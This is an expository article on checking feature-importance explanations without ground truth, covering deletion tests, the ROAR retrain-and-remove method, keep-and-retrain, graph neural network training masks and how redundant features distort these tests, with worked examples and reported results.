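# Checking feature-importance explanations without ground truth: retraining on ablated features and excluding nodes from the training loss

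## Feature-importance explanations and the missing ground truth

A feature-importance explanation, or attribution, gives each input of a machine-learning model a score for how much it mattered to a particular prediction. The inputs can be columns of a table, pixels of an image, words of a text, or nodes and edges of a graph. An explainer is a method that computes these scores. Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers, mostly for neural networks, which have so many weights that a person learns very little from reading them. Different explainers often give different scores for the same prediction, and there is usually no correct set of scores to compare them with, so researchers rely on indirect checks.

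### Importance scores in a small classifier

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on US health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model had four inputs: age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. A linear model multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $\beta_i$ and adds up the results. One common importance score for it is

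$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of that input over the data. The table works this out for one imaginary person. The weights are invented, but their signs match those in the model that Chen and colleagues trained.

| Feature | Weight | This person | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 0.08 | 70 | 50 | +1.60 |
| Income ratio | −0.20 | 1.5 | 2.5 | +0.20 |
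| Waist (cm) | −0.01 | 110 | 100 | −0.10 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | −0.004 | 130 | 125 | −0.02 |
| Body mass index | not in the model | 31 | 28 | 0 |

The scores add up to 1.68, the difference between the model's output for this person and its output for an average person. Age accounts for nearly all of it. A larger waist lowers the predicted risk here, which may be medically wrong, but the score correctly describes the model.

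A neural network has no single weight per input, and explainers replace the weight in different ways. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient, meaning the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Close to a given image, the gradient plays the part that the weight plays in a linear model. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

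$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the rest, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. This makes the resulting picture less speckled.

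These choices can change how a prediction is explained. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four explainers to one prediction of a neural network for diabetes. The patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis under SHAP, a widely used explainer, but in favour of it under Integrated Gradients. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

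### Why there is no answer key

A ground-truth explanation is the correct list of what a model relied on, and it exists only where researchers have constructed the case so that they know the answer. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it.

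Human judgement cannot replace the missing ground truth. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how well it agrees with what the trained model relies on. People can judge plausibility, but they cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation that is plausible but wrong. They also doubt that any explainer will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model, and they recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness.

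Early evaluations still relied heavily on plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues inspected maps for a random sample of 200 images, looking for highlights on the object and not the background. They explained that they had no ground truth for anything more quantitative. They also conceded that the speckle in raw gradient maps might be accurate, marking scattered pixels that are central to the network's decision. If so, a cleaner map is less faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for tests that measure how much of the score falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. Their attribution for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf it sat on, and a network may well use the leaf.

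Attribution methods can also disagree when the model is fully known. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey make the more general point that every attribution depends on a choice of what it means for a feature to be absent. Ground truth is therefore missing partly because we lack knowledge about the network and partly because there is no agreed definition of importance.

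### What the model uses and what the data contain

The body mass index row in the table raises a question that later tests often blur. The model does not use body mass index, so its score is zero. Yet body mass index goes along with waist circumference, and in the data it may well carry information about mortality. There are two separate questions here:

- the **model question**: which inputs does this trained model use?
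- the **data question**: which inputs carry information about the label?

Chen and colleagues show how a small technical choice moves an explainer from one to the other. Shapley-based explainers need the model's output when some features are unknown, so they must fill those features in. An interventional explainer does this without regard to the known features, while an observational explainer uses values typical of people who share them. The two agree when the features are independent, but the observational explainer spreads the scores among correlated features. For the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, with every average at zero and the input (1, 1, 1), the interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variance, the observational scores are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. This is also why body mass index received a nonzero observational score in the mortality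 model, which had no access to it.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats the observational choice as a misconception when the aim is to attribute a model's output. Chen and colleagues are more permissive and give an example for each choice. Their example for the interventional choice is a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what this particular bank's model responds to. In loan data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in order of importance, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was a logistic regression, and setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the interventional score itself.

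In their other case, biological discovery, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso, a linear method that tends to keep a few members of a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave scores to informative genes that the Lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would prefer that ranking, even though it describes the fitted model less accurately.

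Faithfulness concerns only which features the model relies on. A test that instead measures information in the data can therefore fail a faithful explainer or pass an unfaithful one, even if it is run correctly.

### The deletion test

The most common check without ground truth is the deletion test. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) developed it for images as region perturbation. The tester ranks the inputs of each example by their importance scores, replaces the highest-ranked ones with something uninformative, and runs the same trained model on the altered example. Repeating this with more and more inputs replaced gives a curve of the model's output score. If the explainer has found what the model relies on, the curve should fall quickly, and faster than a random baseline in which the replaced inputs are chosen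 at random. The test requires little computation and no human annotation. It also keeps the original model in place, so it is at least meant to measure what that model relies on.

Its flaw is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Suppose a neural network for mortality used both waist circumference and body mass index, and the tester sets the waist of a very heavy person to the population average. Almost nobody in the training data has that combination, so training did little to constrain the network's output for it. The output may change a great deal for reasons unrelated to how much the network relied on the waist. An image with thousands of grey pixels scattered over it is a more extreme case. Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2017 that the score might drop simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered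 image, though they considered this less of a worry for linear and logistic models. The problem was one of their reasons for giving up on empirical tests and arguing from axioms.

A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the model lost information it needed or that its inputs were unlike any it was trained on, and the deletion test cannot separate these effects. The effect of unfamiliar inputs can be very large. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

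Using a gentler replacement value has limited benefit. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared several values and found that those that remove information most effectively also push images out of the training distribution fastest. Other researchers replace the deleted part with realistic content. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), for example, describes a method that regenerates the input without changing the model.

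The retraining test sets the important inputs to a constant in both the training and test data, then trains a new model, which has therefore seen the constant during training. Sarpong and Commey count this among the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift. However, the test measures the new model's accuracy, which depends on what information is left in the data, so the result may reflect the data rather than the model being explained.

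### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Each node's features record which of 1,433 words occur in the paper. The task, called node classification, is to assign every paper to one of seven subject classes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, or about 5% of the nodes. *Quantum Graph Convolutional Networks* (2026) still uses this set-up, a whole graph with a small labelled part.

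A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's output from the node's own features and those of nearby nodes. It does so by message passing. In each layer a node receives a message from every neighbour, combines the messages, and updates its own representation with the result. In Kipf and Welling's network one layer is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\big).$$

Row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the current representation of node $i$, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the original features. The matrix $\hat{A}$ is a rescaled table of the edges, with a link added from every node to itself. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ mixes each node's representation with its neighbours'. $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, which all nodes share, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each layer carries information one step along the edges, so a network with $k$ layers bases each prediction on nodes up to $k$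 steps away. Kipf and Welling normally used two layers, so the prediction for a paper can depend on the papers it shares a citation link with and on the papers linked to those.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a semi-supervised loss, which counts errors on the labelled nodes only. Let $T$ be the set of labelled training nodes, $|T|$ their number, and $p_i(y_i)$ the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y_i$ of node $i$. The loss is

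$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \log p_i(y_i).$$

With two labelled nodes and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 for their correct classes, the loss is (0.223 + 0.693)/2 ≈ 0.46. Kipf and Welling use a sum instead of an average. The difference matters when the size of $T$ changes, because removing nodes shrinks the sum but leaves any penalty on large weights unchanged, so the penalty has relatively more influence.

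Nodes outside $T$ still take part in training. Their classes do not appear in the loss, but their features reach the labelled nodes through $\hat{A}$ and so affect $p_i(y_i)$. Using the graph improves accuracy considerably. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer graph convolutional network and 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignores the edges. A labelled node's features enter its own prediction and those of nearby nodes, and its label helps determine the weights that the network applies to every node. This effect on the weights is the node's label influence.

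Explainers for GNNs take the learned weights as given and look for the features and edges behind a prediction. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) searches for a small subgraph and a small set of node features that together preserve as much information as possible about the trained network's prediction. Gradient methods also work on GNNs and give each neighbouring node one score. Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that this kind of importance is specific to the model, since another network may have learned to rely on other nodes. They also point out that each prediction needs its own calculation, because running two together merges the scores of any neighbour they share.

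An explanation can be accurate about a graph model and still be wrong about the world, just as with tabular data. In *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of drug-discovery networks, Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026) warn that a faithful explanation may highlight proteins that have many connections, or that scientists have studied heavily, and miss the mechanism of the disease. The explanation would then correctly describe a model that relies on how connected or well studied a protein is instead of its role in the disease.

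The word "mask" has two meanings in the tests of such explanations. A removal mask is the pattern of which inputs a tester has replaced, for example the positions of the grey pixels in an image. A training mask is the list of labelled nodes whose errors count in the loss, the set $T$ above. A removal mask changes what the network receives as input. Taking a node out of the training mask leaves its features and edges where they were and deletes one term from the sum. (Ying and colleagues also speak of a "graph mask" and a "feature mask", but these are quantities that GNNExplainer learns, and they amount to importance scores.)

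## Retraining with the important features set to a constant

The retraining test alters the data in the same way as the deletion test, then trains a new model on the altered data. Its best-known version is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, a workshop version of their benchmark paper. They reasoned that the more accurately an explainer ranks features, the more accuracy a new model should lose when trained without the top-ranked ones.

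### The procedure

For an image classifier, ROAR has the following steps:

1. Train a network on the unmodified images. This is the network whose explanations are under test.
2. Run the explainer on every image in the training set and the test set, so that each pixel has a score.
3. Rank the pixels of each image by score.
4. Choose a fraction $t$ and replace the top $t$ of the pixels in each image with a constant. Hooker and colleagues used the per-channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value.
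5. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
6. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with other random starting weights and average the results. Then repeat from step 4 with other values of $t$, and from step 2 with other explainers.

The result is a curve of test accuracy against $t$ for each explainer $g$, and a lower curve counts as better. At $t = 0$ all the curves start at the accuracy of the unmodified data. At $t = 1$ every image is the same blank rectangle and a network can only guess. Between these ends nobody knows how low the curve of a perfect explainer should be, because that would require knowing the true importance of the pixels. The test therefore only compares explainers. Its minimum standard is a random baseline. If $A(t, g)$ is the accuracy after removal according to $g$,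 then $g$ does better than chance at $t$ when

$$A(t, g) < A(t, \text{random}).$$

Removing features and refitting is an old idea in statistics. In recursive feature elimination, for example, an analyst fits a model, drops the weakest features, refits, and recomputes the importance scores. ROAR, introduced in a 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues, drops the strongest features instead and takes all its scores from the first network. Hooker and colleagues accept that some models would need new scores after each retraining, such as a decision stump, which ignores most of its inputs. They considered this unnecessary for neural networks, and their experiments were too large to recompute the scores each time.

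### Why the constant requires a new model

Replacing pixels with grey can itself change the output of a network that has never trained on such images. The network multiplies the grey value by its weights like any other value, and a scatter of grey dots may raise the output for classes with a speckled texture. Hooker and colleagues call a constant $c$ uninformative only if it occurs in the model's training data and is independent of the label. A network trained on images with grey pixels can learn that the grey value does not help to predict the class. This is why, in the earlier ImageNet comparison with a random 90% of the pixels replaced, networks trained on the modified images did much better than the original network, although the test images contained the same information for both.

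Research on missing data supports the same practice. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) considers a table with gaps in one column, which an analyst fills with a single number. It proves that a sufficiently flexible learning method, given unlimited data, then predicts as well as the incomplete data allow, as long as the number is the same in training and test data. Because the method can learn which number marks a gap, the choice of number does not matter in theory, and the mean is a reasonable default because it leaves the column's average unchanged. If the analyst fills the training data with the training mean and the test data with the test mean, the model may fail to recognise the gaps. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) gives a more general condition, which is that the model can almost always detect whether a value was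 originally missing.

Real datasets are finite, and a pixel replaced with the mean colour can be hard to tell from an original one, as in a photograph of a grey wall. Some of the accuracy lost in ROAR may therefore come from the difficulty of learning from altered images rather than from missing information. The random baseline partly controls for this, because its images are altered too.

Choosing the constant takes more thought for tabular data than for images. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) studied deletion tests on tabular data. They preferred the median of each column to zero, which may be an odd value for a quantity such as age, and used the most common category for categorical features. Neural networks usually receive a categorical feature in one-hot form, with a column of zeros and ones for each category. The average of such a column might be 0.3, which corresponds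 to no category, so Hameed and colleagues add up the scores of each feature's columns and replace those columns together.

Retraining makes the odd value harmless but gives another reason to treat all the columns in a one-hot group together. Exactly one column in the group contains a 1, so any column can be worked out from the others. If a tester sets only the "married" column to a constant, the new model can still identify married people because they have zeros in all the other marital-status columns. The change therefore removes no information, however important marital status was.

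### One removal mask per input or one for all

In ROAR, every image has its own removal mask. This suits photographs, where a bird may be in any part of the frame. But the arrangement of the replaced pixels then also differs between images, and the new network can use that arrangement as a clue to the class.

With tabular data, testers often remove the same columns from every row. Katakam (2026) did this in *AGOP-IxG* for five explainers on two datasets, Adult Income and Credit Card Default. For each explainer, Katakam averaged the scores over the training rows to rank the columns, set the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50% to their training mean in every row, and retrained. This amounts to deleting those columns, because a column with the same value in every row carries no information.

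The choice affects which explainers do well. Suppose age decides most people's predictions, while an extreme blood-pressure reading decides a few. If features are removed per input, those few lose blood pressure and everyone else loses age. With a single ranking, age comes first and everyone loses it, so an explainer gets little credit for recognising the exceptions. On three synthetic datasets, where the true scores for each row were known, Katakam's own explainer had the best rank correlation with them, but it came last of the five on Adult and third on Credit. Katakam attributes this to the averaging.

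The differences on the real data were small. On Adult, Katakam reports an area under the accuracy curve of between 0.394 and 0.4005 from 0 to 50% removal. Dividing by the width of the range gives an average accuracy of 78.8% to 80.1%, compared with 81.5% on the full data. Even the most damaging ranking lowered the new models' accuracy by less than three percentage points on average. Katakam concludes that the five explainers find comparably important features. However, the scores would also be close together if the columns were so interchangeable that no ranking could lower accuracy much, and the comparison has no random ranking to test this. The 104 columns of the Adult data include one-hot columns, which Katakam ranked separately, so some of the removals may have taken away no information.

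Hameed and colleagues recommend several reference points for deletion tests on tabular data, and these would also be useful here. One is removing features in random order. Another is a model trained on shuffled labels, which shows what accuracy is possible when there is nothing to learn. This accuracy can be well above 50% if one class is much more common than the other. They also add four columns of random numbers to the data. A real feature that scores lower than these columns is probably unimportant, and changes in the curve after its removal deserve little attention.

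For a fixed set of features and a linear model, it is possible to calculate exactly what retraining changes. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, compare the increase in mean squared error with and without it. Take an outcome $Y = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \text{noise}$, where both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Setting $X_1$ to its mean increases the error by

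$$\beta_1^2 \ \text{ without retraining, and by } \ \beta_1^2(1 - \rho^2) \ \text{ with retraining.}$$

With $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the increase is 1 without retraining and 0.36 with it. The second is smaller because the retrained model gives $X_2$ a new weight. Gao and colleagues want to know how much a variable matters for the outcome, so they say that the calculation without retraining overestimates importance. They also say that this calculation is better for finding out how much the variable affects a given model. In the terms of the previous section, 1 is the answer to the model question and 0.36 is the answer to the data question.

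Neither form of removal tests an individual explanation. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its catalogue of evaluation metrics that retraining tests measure how informative the selected features are on average. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) similarly describes ROAR as a test of which variables matter to the model's accuracy rather than to any specific prediction. A bank cannot use ROAR to check whether the explanation for one rejected applicant is right. It can at most learn whether the explainer tends to pick informative features in that kind of data.

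### A test on artificial data

Hooker and colleagues checked their procedure on data for which they knew the informative features. Each example has 16 features and a label:

$$x = \frac{a\,z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Here $z$ is the signal, $\eta$ is noise that the features share, and $\varepsilon$ is a small amount of further noise. All three come from a standard normal distribution. The vectors $a$ and $d$ stay the same for the whole dataset, and only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal. The model is linear. Hooker and colleagues compared the correct ranking with a random one and with the reverse of the correct ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first.

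Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the inverted ranking, so the worst possible explainer would have scored well on a deletion test. With retraining, accuracy under the inverted ranking did not fall until 75% of the features were gone, because the first 12 features removed were all uninformative. Under the correct ranking, removing 25% of the features removes all the signal, and no model can do better than chance after that.

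The old model suffered from the loss of uninformative features because it had a use for them. A smaller example, invented for illustration, shows how. Let there be three features,

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = z + 2\eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta .$$

The third feature alone carries no information about the label. But a model that computes $x_1 - x_3$ cancels the noise, recovers $z$ and classifies every example correctly. If a tester sets $x_3$ to its mean of zero, the same model outputs $z + \eta$, which has the same sign as $z$ only 75% of the time. A new model trained without $x_3$ can compute $2x_1 - x_2$, which also equals $z$, and reach 100% accuracy.

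Hooker and colleagues count the fall in performance without retraining as an error of the deletion test. They are right if the aim is to find features that carry information about the label. But the original model in the small example does depend on $x_3$, so an explainer that gave $x_3$ a high score would be faithful to that model. Under ROAR, removing $x_3$ would cause no loss in performance, and the explainer would get no credit for the score. The toy experiment therefore confirms that ROAR can identify uninformative features, but not that it can identify features the model does not use.

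### How the authors read the result

According to Hooker and colleagues, if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. They take such a drop as a good sign for the explainer.

They give two possible reasons why accuracy does not drop. First, the removed inputs may have been of no use to the model, including when it could not use the information they contained, as when the relationship is nonlinear and the model is linear. In their view, ROAR behaves as it should in this case. Second, the inputs may have been informative but redundant, so the new model found the same information in other features.

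A drop in accuracy shows that new networks could not compensate for the missing pixels. The original network plausibly relied on those pixels too, since it has the same architecture and learned the same task, but the drop doesn't establish this because ROAR never runs the original network on the altered images. A reviewer of the 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues raised this point and asked them to say more clearly what ROAR measures.

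### The image experiments of 2018 and 2019

The main experiments used photographs from ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Birdsnap (47,386 images of birds) and Food 101 (75,750 images of dishes). Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 explainers at five levels of removal, from 10% to 90% of the pixels. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, five times for each combination and averaged the results.

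Three of the explainers were basic methods. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients appeared in the previous section. The third, Guided Backprop, computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the network. The other explainers were modifications of these three, including SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

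One of the two controls was a random baseline, which uses neither the network nor the image. The other was a Sobel filter, a fixed formula for finding edges, which uses the image but not the network. An explainer with access to the trained weights should be able to beat both. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent after replacing the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Lower values are better, except in the first row.

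| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

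Networks retrained on a random tenth of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph lost only 13 percentage points of accuracy. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and Hooker and colleagues conclude that many of them are redundant.

All three basic explainers did worse than random removal and the edge filter at this level. Hooker and colleagues write that this holds at every level of removal, but their detailed results contain small exceptions. With 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backprop did slightly better than random removal on Food 101 and on Birdsnap, where it lowered accuracy to 58.47%, compared with 60.11% for random removal.

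Chance variation between training runs cannot explain the large gaps at 90%. Hooker and colleagues ran the same treatment twice, once as removing a random 90% of the pixels and once as keeping a random 10%, so the difference between the two results reflects chance. That difference is 0.07 percentage points on ImageNet, 0.24 on Food 101 and 0.88 on Birdsnap. The gap between gradients and random removal on Birdsnap is about 18 points.

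A ranking unrelated to the image's content should score about the same as the random baseline, so "no better than random" doesn't explain a gap that large. If an explainer does much worse, the pixels it ranks lowest must be especially useful to a new network. Plain SmoothGrad, applied to gradients, is the most extreme case. With only the 10% of pixels it ranked lowest left in the images, new networks reached 65.02% accuracy on Birdsnap and 83.14% on Food 101, less than two points below their accuracy on complete images.

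Part of the reason may be that pixels with negative scores rank below those with zero scores and so are removed last. Hooker and colleagues tried squaring the scores of the basic explainers, which ranks pixels the same way as ignoring the sign. All three explainers then did slightly better than random. For Guided Backprop, the improvement at 90% removal was 8.43 points. The researchers suggest that the size of a score may be a better indicator of importance than its sign.

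Squaring alone does not account for the results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which pushed accuracy far below the random baseline on all three datasets. The two methods produce similar rankings for a simple mathematical reason. If $g$ is the score of a pixel in a noisy copy of the image, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \overline{g^2} - \left(\overline{g}\right)^2,$$

where the bar means the average over the copies. SmoothGrad-Squared uses the first term. When positive and negative values nearly cancel, the second term is close to zero and VarGrad gives almost the same scores. This leaves open why either should do so well. Hooker and colleagues had no full explanation. One reviewer suspected that ROAR favours explainers with smooth, coarse maps over those that pick out scattered pixels, and asked for a test with an explainer of the coarse kind.

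Later experiments have found similar failures of the basic methods. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) tested gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three smaller image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed. All nine accuracies were higher than with random removal, although the difference for Integrated Gradients on the STL10 photographs (60.66% against 60.19%) could be chance. The largest gap was on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 84.16% with SmoothGrad and 63.34% with random removal. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop ranked as most important did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of the pixels were gone.

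The finding is therefore reproducible, but researchers disagree about what it means. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the basic explainers are inaccurate. Cai and colleagues find it hard to reconcile such poor results with the theory behind these methods and argue that the problem is ROAR.

### Keeping the important pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain (KAR), in which the tester leaves the highest-ranked pixels in place and replaces the rest. If the explainer is good, accuracy should stay high. They found that the results were too similar to distinguish the explainers well, and they based their conclusions on ROAR.

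On ImageNet, a random 10% of the pixels gives 63.60% accuracy and complete images give 76.68%, so even a perfect selection of pixels can beat the random baseline by only about 13 points. Removing pixels allows much larger differences, since a good ranking can in principle reduce accuracy from 63.53% to almost nothing. Hooker and colleagues infer that maintaining accuracy is harder without the most important pixels than with them.

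On Birdsnap, KAR separates the explainers from chance much better. The table compares the two tests on this dataset, each with a tenth of the image's pixels left.

| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 10% kept (higher is better) | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradients | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 55.32 | 12.40 |
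| VarGrad on gradients | 55.03 | 9.23 |

Integrated Gradients is far better than random in the first column and far worse in the second. The top and bottom tenths of its pixel ranking are both almost as informative as the complete image, which gives 66.65% accuracy. On KAR alone, Integrated Gradients would seem to be an excellent explainer and better than VarGrad, but ROAR reverses that order. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are the only methods in the table that pass both tests, because they leave little information in the pixels they rank lowest. But they do not always pass KAR. On ImageNet, the top 10% of pixels from VarGrad on gradients gave only 53.38% accuracy, about ten points less than a random 10%.

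Cai and colleagues reject the verdict on KAR. They argue that the original comparison mixed explainers that give signed scores with explainers that give only positive ones, which made ROAR look more discriminating than it is. In their experiment on STL10, the top 10% of pixels gave 71.99% for Integrated Gradients, 62.71% for SmoothGrad and 60.42% for plain gradients, compared with 60.19% for random pixels. Integrated Gradients is clearly separated from random pixels, but plain gradients hardly are. Cai and colleagues regard this order as correct because theory led them to expect it, which is weaker support than agreement with a known answer would be.

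### The computing cost

ROAR takes a lot of computation because every point on every curve requires training new networks. The 18 explainers, three datasets, five levels of removal and two directions of removal produced 540 altered datasets. With five training runs on each, that comes to 2,700 networks.

The scores also take a lot of computation. A deletion test requires scores only for test images, often only some of them, whereas ROAR also requires them for the whole training set. Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps for Integrated Gradients and 15 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. Combining the two takes 25 × 15 = 375 gradient calculations per image, or about 500 million for all of ImageNet.

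Few later researchers have repeated the test on that scale. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap but left out ImageNet because of the number of retraining sessions. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* applied ROAR to only two explainers, although it compared more with tests that need less computation. Cai and colleagues propose saving time by briefly adjusting the original network instead of training a new one. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) again used CIFAR-10. Removing the half of the pixels that its new explainer ranked as most important reduced accuracy to about 30%, lower than with any competing method.

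Results from CIFAR-10 may not hold for larger photographs. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels, so removing 90% leaves about 100. A ResNet-50 usually receives ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, so removing the same percentage leaves about 5,000. This gives the new network much more to learn from, and the remaining pixels may still show the outline of an object.

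## Redundant features and the change of model

ROAR evaluates an explanation of one network by measuring the accuracy of other networks trained without the removed features. This is least reliable when features are redundant, because a new network can get the removed information from the features that remain.

### Two copies of one feature

An invented dataset has three binary features and two equally common classes. Feature $x_1$ always equals the label, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and $x_3$ is a coin toss. A trained model outputs $x_1$ and ignores the other two features, so it is always right. A faithful explanation of this model gives all the importance to $x_1$.

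Setting $x_1$ to a constant lowers the old model's accuracy to 50%, but a retrained model uses $x_2$ and stays at 100%. Retraining also gives 100% when only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ is removed, so when one feature is removed, ROAR gives the correct explanation the same score as one that names the coin toss as important. The scores differ once two of the three features are removed. The table gives average accuracies after retraining, with ties in the ranking broken at random.

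| Explanation | Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | One feature removed | Two features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 75% |
| Credit shared between the copies | ½, ½, 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Names the coin toss | 0, 0, 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Random ranking | none | 100% | 83% |

The correct explanation gives both $x_2$ and $x_3$ a score of zero, so the tester removes $x_2$ second only half of the time. The explanation that shares the credit gets a better result, even though the model never uses $x_2$. The observational explainers that Chen and colleagues describe would produce these shared scores.

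How often real models neglect one of two similar features depends on the type of model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study equally useful features with correlation $\rho$. For gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, they derive that the favoured feature's importance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, or about 5 times when $\rho = 0.9$. The Lasso assigns all the importance to one feature, while in random forests the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. In neural networks, the imbalance depends on the random starting weights. Chance can also decide which feature ranks higher. When Caraker and colleagues retrained models with another random seed, they found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

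An explainer can also score well by naming a useful feature that the model ignores. *AttributionLab* points out that trained models sometimes ignore features that are relevant to the label. Suppose $x_1$ agrees with the label in 80% of examples and $x_2$ in 90%, their errors are independent, and the model uses only $x_1$. A new model trained without $x_1$ reaches 90% accuracy, and one trained without $x_2$ reaches 80%. Since lower accuracy after retraining counts as better, the explanation that wrongly names $x_2$ scores better than the correct one.

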